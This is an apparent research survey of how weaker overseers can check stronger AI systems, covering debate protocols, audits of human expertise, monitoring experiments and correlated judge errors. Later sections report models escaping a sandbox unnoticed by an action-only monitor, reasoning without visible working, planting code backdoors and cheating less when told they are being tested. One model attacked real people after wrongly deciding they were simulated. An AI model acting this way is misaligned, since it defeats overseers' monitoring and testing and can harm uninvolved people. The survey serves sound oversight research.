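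The second debater needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaim is false. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every individual question, rather than only on average, whatever the other debater does. But the first debater must be able to answer every subclaim in some stable argument. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. If every level of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any reliable checker needs on the order of ρ^d questions. Better protocols exist for computer programs whose code the checker can read, but a checker can't inspect human judgement in this way.

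The judge may need to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, which is about 33 bits for a billion gates. This count excludes the debaters' work, which may be far greater.

These results assume that the judge's answers are correct. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that must learn how the judge decides, one verdict at a time, without ever seeing the right answers. For any d greater than 1, there are problems where the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but where k wrong verdicts force on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the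 error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels, but in a debate it can remain many times higher than the rate of wrong verdicts.

Lechner and colleagues also found problems that adversarial debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The second cooperating debater raises objections to find out how the judge decides, which an opponent trying to win may have no reason to do.

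They also question whether an AI's advantage is mainly computational. On a widely held view, an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine, so even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. When an AI such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold appears to solve such problems, it has probably learned patterns in the cases that nature produces. A debater that relies on such a pattern may have no chain of subclaims that ends in something the judge already knows, so the judge would have to test the pattern against new data.

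## Measurements of what a less informed judge misses

New data can also show whether a particular overseer is missing something. Some researchers take decisions that people have already made and check whether one party's judgment adds anything to another's. Others set up a contest in which the judge has less information than the AI, and count how often the judge is right. A judge may lack evidence or ability, and these need different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment measures.

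### Swapping judgments between similar cases

A hospital can't tell whether its doctors add anything to an algorithm just by comparing how often each is right. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example. Suppose an outcome equals X + U plus some noise. An algorithm sees only X and uses it well. A doctor sees both X and U but notes only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the doctor, yet the doctor's judgment contains information about U that no algorithm could get from X.

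Their test needs a record that lists, for each case, what the algorithm could see, what the expert judged and what happened. It works as follows:

1. Pair up cases that look the same to the algorithm, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and if it lands heads, swap the expert's two judgments.
3. Count how many errors the shuffled judgments make.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
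5. Find the fraction of shuffled records that do better than the real one, breaking ties at random.

If the expert uses only what the algorithm sees, it makes no difference which judgment goes with which case in a pair, so the real record should look like any other shuffle. If almost no shuffle does as well as the real record, the expert probably knows something that the algorithm doesn't. This test matches cases on all the algorithm's inputs, whereas cross-calibration groups them by the parties' forecasts. A positive result therefore applies to every algorithm that uses the same inputs, however sophisticated.

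Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days of going home. About 42% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

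| Rule for admitting patients | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among those with a bad outcome | Sent home, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians appear to have used information beyond the score's nine inputs, even though the figures above suggest that the hospitals might as well have used the score. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs, then tested the effect of swapping the decisions within each pair. Swapping mattered only in the 44 pairs where both the decisions and the outcomes differed. In 42 of these, the physicians had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent the other home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. If they had known nothing beyond the nine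 inputs, the split should have been close to 22 and 22. When the decisions were swapped at random within pairs, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand did as well as the real record. The test needs a long record, because with only 100 pairs the split was 5 to 1, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 11% of the time.

This result measures missing evidence. No amount of computation can distinguish two patients whose inputs are identical, so the physicians must have used information that the score leaves out. They might have learned from a patient that he was taking blood thinners. Shuffling the decisions within all 1,000 pairs would add only about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, lowering overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

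Another possible explanation is that admission itself may have made that outcome more likely, since doctors can more easily perform an urgent procedure on someone who is already in hospital. The test would count this as expertise. Alur and colleagues think the hospitals' practices greatly reduce this problem, because a specialist, rather than the admitting physician, decides on the procedure, and readmissions reveal many of the patients who should not have gone home.

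An overseer could run the same test on an agent's forecasts by pairing plans that look alike to the overseer. But close matches are hard to find when the evidence is detailed. Even with nine simple inputs, 265 of the 1,808 possible pairs didn't match exactly, and two long software plans will hardly ever match.

### Cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relax the requirement that cases match. They choose a class of algorithms and look for groups of cases within which no algorithm in the class makes predictions that correlate noticeably with the outcome. If a person's judgments do correlate with the outcome within such a group, those judgments add information that none of the algorithms provides.

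One experiment uses 500 chest X-rays, eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The radiologists and algorithms had to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists was treated as the truth. Over all 500 X-rays, the two groups did about equally well. But for 148 patients, or 29.6%, every algorithm answered "collapsed", so the algorithms' answers couldn't separate the sick from the healthy within this group. All three radiologists' answers correlated better with the truth there than any algorithm's.

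The reported percentages imply that 106 of these patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly judged that 18 of the 42 had no collapsed lung, but wrongly judged the same of 17 of the 106. The radiologist was therefore right about 107 of the 148 patients, compared with 106 for the algorithms, so letting this radiologist decide would have gained almost nothing. The radiologist's opinion is still useful when combined with the algorithms' results. In this group, the chance of a collapsed lung is 72% before hearing the opinion, 79% if the radiologist says "collapsed" and 49% if not. If a treatment were worthwhile only above a 60% chance, for example, the opinion would change what the hospital does for 35 patients.

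Because the radiologists saw only the X-rays, which the algorithms also had, this experiment measures a difference in ability. The radiologists found information in the images that the algorithms missed. Part of their advantage may be an artefact, though, because other radiologists supplied the ground truth and may read images in similar ways.

Alur and colleagues also studied people who looked at photographs of groups that had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A predictor that used 33 recorded features of the photos, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, while the best-performing set of human subjects was right 67.3% of the time. Yet among photos that the predictor scored alike, the people's guesses still correlated with success. The people had more evidence, because they saw the whole photo. They may also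 have used the recorded features better than the predictor did, because the researchers compared the guesses only with fairly simple decision trees, and a more powerful algorithm might have got more out of the same features.

These tests show whether someone has something to add, and later work tries to measure how much it could help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) calculates the most a person could gain in a given decision from information they aren't yet using, both for a whole source and for single predictions. People improved more over working alone when they worked with an AI model that had more of this information. A more accurate model won't always have more of it. As Amin and colleagues point out, the model may have improved only at things its user already knows.

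### Contests between an AI and a weaker overseer

In 2024, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues withheld evidence from a judge by having language models debate a text the judge couldn't read. According to Engels, the two groups found that interacting with a stronger model can improve a judge's accuracy, but they tried only a few models and did not compare judges systematically.

Engels compared many models across four games, rating each model separately in each game for how well it oversaw and how well it evaded oversight. On this scale, a player 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Engels measured the models' general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots by people's votes, then fitted lines to show how the ratings in each game rise with general ability.

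| Game | What the overseer lacks | Effect of greater general ability | Calculated success, 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | Who has the secret role | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | The right answer | Helps judges, not debaters | 51.7% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | The input that triggers it | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
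| War game about an AI's escape | The AI's plans | Helps overseers, not the AI | 9.4% |

On these estimates, a judge 400 points behind gains very little from a debate. The success rate is far higher in debate than in the other games, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games.

The main debate results measure the judge's ability, because they come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions and have no accompanying text to hide from the judge. Engels also ran debates on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts that the judge can't see. More able judges did better there too, so ability can partly make up for missing evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the judge's ability made hardly any difference.

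The backdoor game also mostly measures ability. The overseer can read the whole program, with the comments removed, and must work out whether it misbehaves on some input. Stronger attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers. Even the strongest attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers. The 10% success rate for overseers was calculated by assuming that the fitted lines never level off, so it deserves less weight than the game results.

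Engels also calculated when a chain of overseers does better than a single overseer. Suppose ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability, and an overseer would lead an equally able opponent by 600 points. Against an opponent 1,000 points more able, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9% of the time. If the gap is split into five steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 62% of the time. But if equally able players are evenly matched, splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. One step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed only 6%. Bootstrapping therefore depends on finding tasks where overseeing is easier than evading.

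All four games vary the players' ability but not what the overseer can see, so they can't show how much one more log or test result would help the overseer.

### A monitor that sees only actions

Developers now commonly use one AI agent to monitor another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the monitor reviews the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them. In one experiment, AISI gave the monitor only the actions and told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach.

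In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These numbers come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

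The monitor was missing the same kind of evidence in every case, so the rise from under 15% to 45% reflects a change in the models. It shows that an overseer with the same access to evidence can miss more as agents improve. The experiment doesn't show how many escapes a monitor would have caught if it had also read the models' reasoning.

That reasoning may also be getting less informative. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less an overseer can learn from what it writes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, that many of the properties that make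 monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

An overseer as able as the agent can still miss the agent's mistakes by making the same ones. Counting how often two models agree isn't a good way to measure this, because two accurate models will often agree just by both being right. A standard correction, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on, is

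similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the models would agree if their errors were independent. For the earlier sources, which are 90% and 70% accurate, it is 66%. If the agent has a randomly flipped copy of the overseer's reading, the two agree 75% of the time, so their similarity is (0.75 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66) = 0.26. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and to use the probability each model assigns to each answer.

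In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions, and 9 models judged whether the answers were right. The judges had no answer key and had to rely on what they knew. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

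In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was the judge and marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge had seen the same questions as the models, so this experiment measures the judge's lack of ability, and more evidence about what the models had seen wouldn't have helped.

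Differences between models can also help one train another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors averaged 79.2%, yet the larger models reached 82.5% after training. They gained most on tasks where the two had made different errors. Some of the gain came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. The larger models trained by supervisors correctly answered 42% of the questions that their supervisors got right but that the larger models missed even when trained on correct answers instead.

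Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different developers. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. If it does, adding more AI judges to a panel will provide less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

The central condition does not address errors that the agent and the overseer share. If both wrongly believe that a plan is safe, the agent's evidence may add nothing to the overseer's, and the agent may have no way to exploit the mistake on purpose, but the plan is still bad. A test of whether the agent's forecasts improve on the overseer's would not detect this error, because it lacks a third party whose errors differ from both of theirs.

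### Whether a record from tests carries over to use

The hospitals' records came from ordinary work, but records of how AI systems behave often come from tests. A system that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reports. When an agent notices signs that a case is a test, those signs become part of its evidence. The overseer can learn from such tests how good its scores are when the agent suspects a test, but it also needs to know how good they are when the agent doesn't.

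The 96% figure alone can't settle this. If the model suspected a test just as often in real use, it couldn't tell the two apart, and its suspicion would give no reason to discount the record. The answer depends on how much more often it suspects a test when there is one, and on what it does differently as a result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both whether four models tend to distinguish tests from deployment and whether they can.

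In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of how much behaviour can change. Models faced a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, chosen because the change was likely to show up there, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

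Suppose, though, that these rates applied to a model that suspected a test in 96% of tests and 5% of real cases. It would cheat in about 8% of tests and 33% of real cases. Thousands of test results would give an overseer a precise estimate of the first rate, but that estimate would be far too low for real cases.

An overseer could count only the runs in which the model didn't mention a test, but few would be left. If only 40 of 1,000 runs qualified and none went wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If all 1,000 counted and none went wrong, the limit would be 0.3%. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during audits. It found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema,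 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that, an overseer doesn't know whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating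 bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently without that suspicion.
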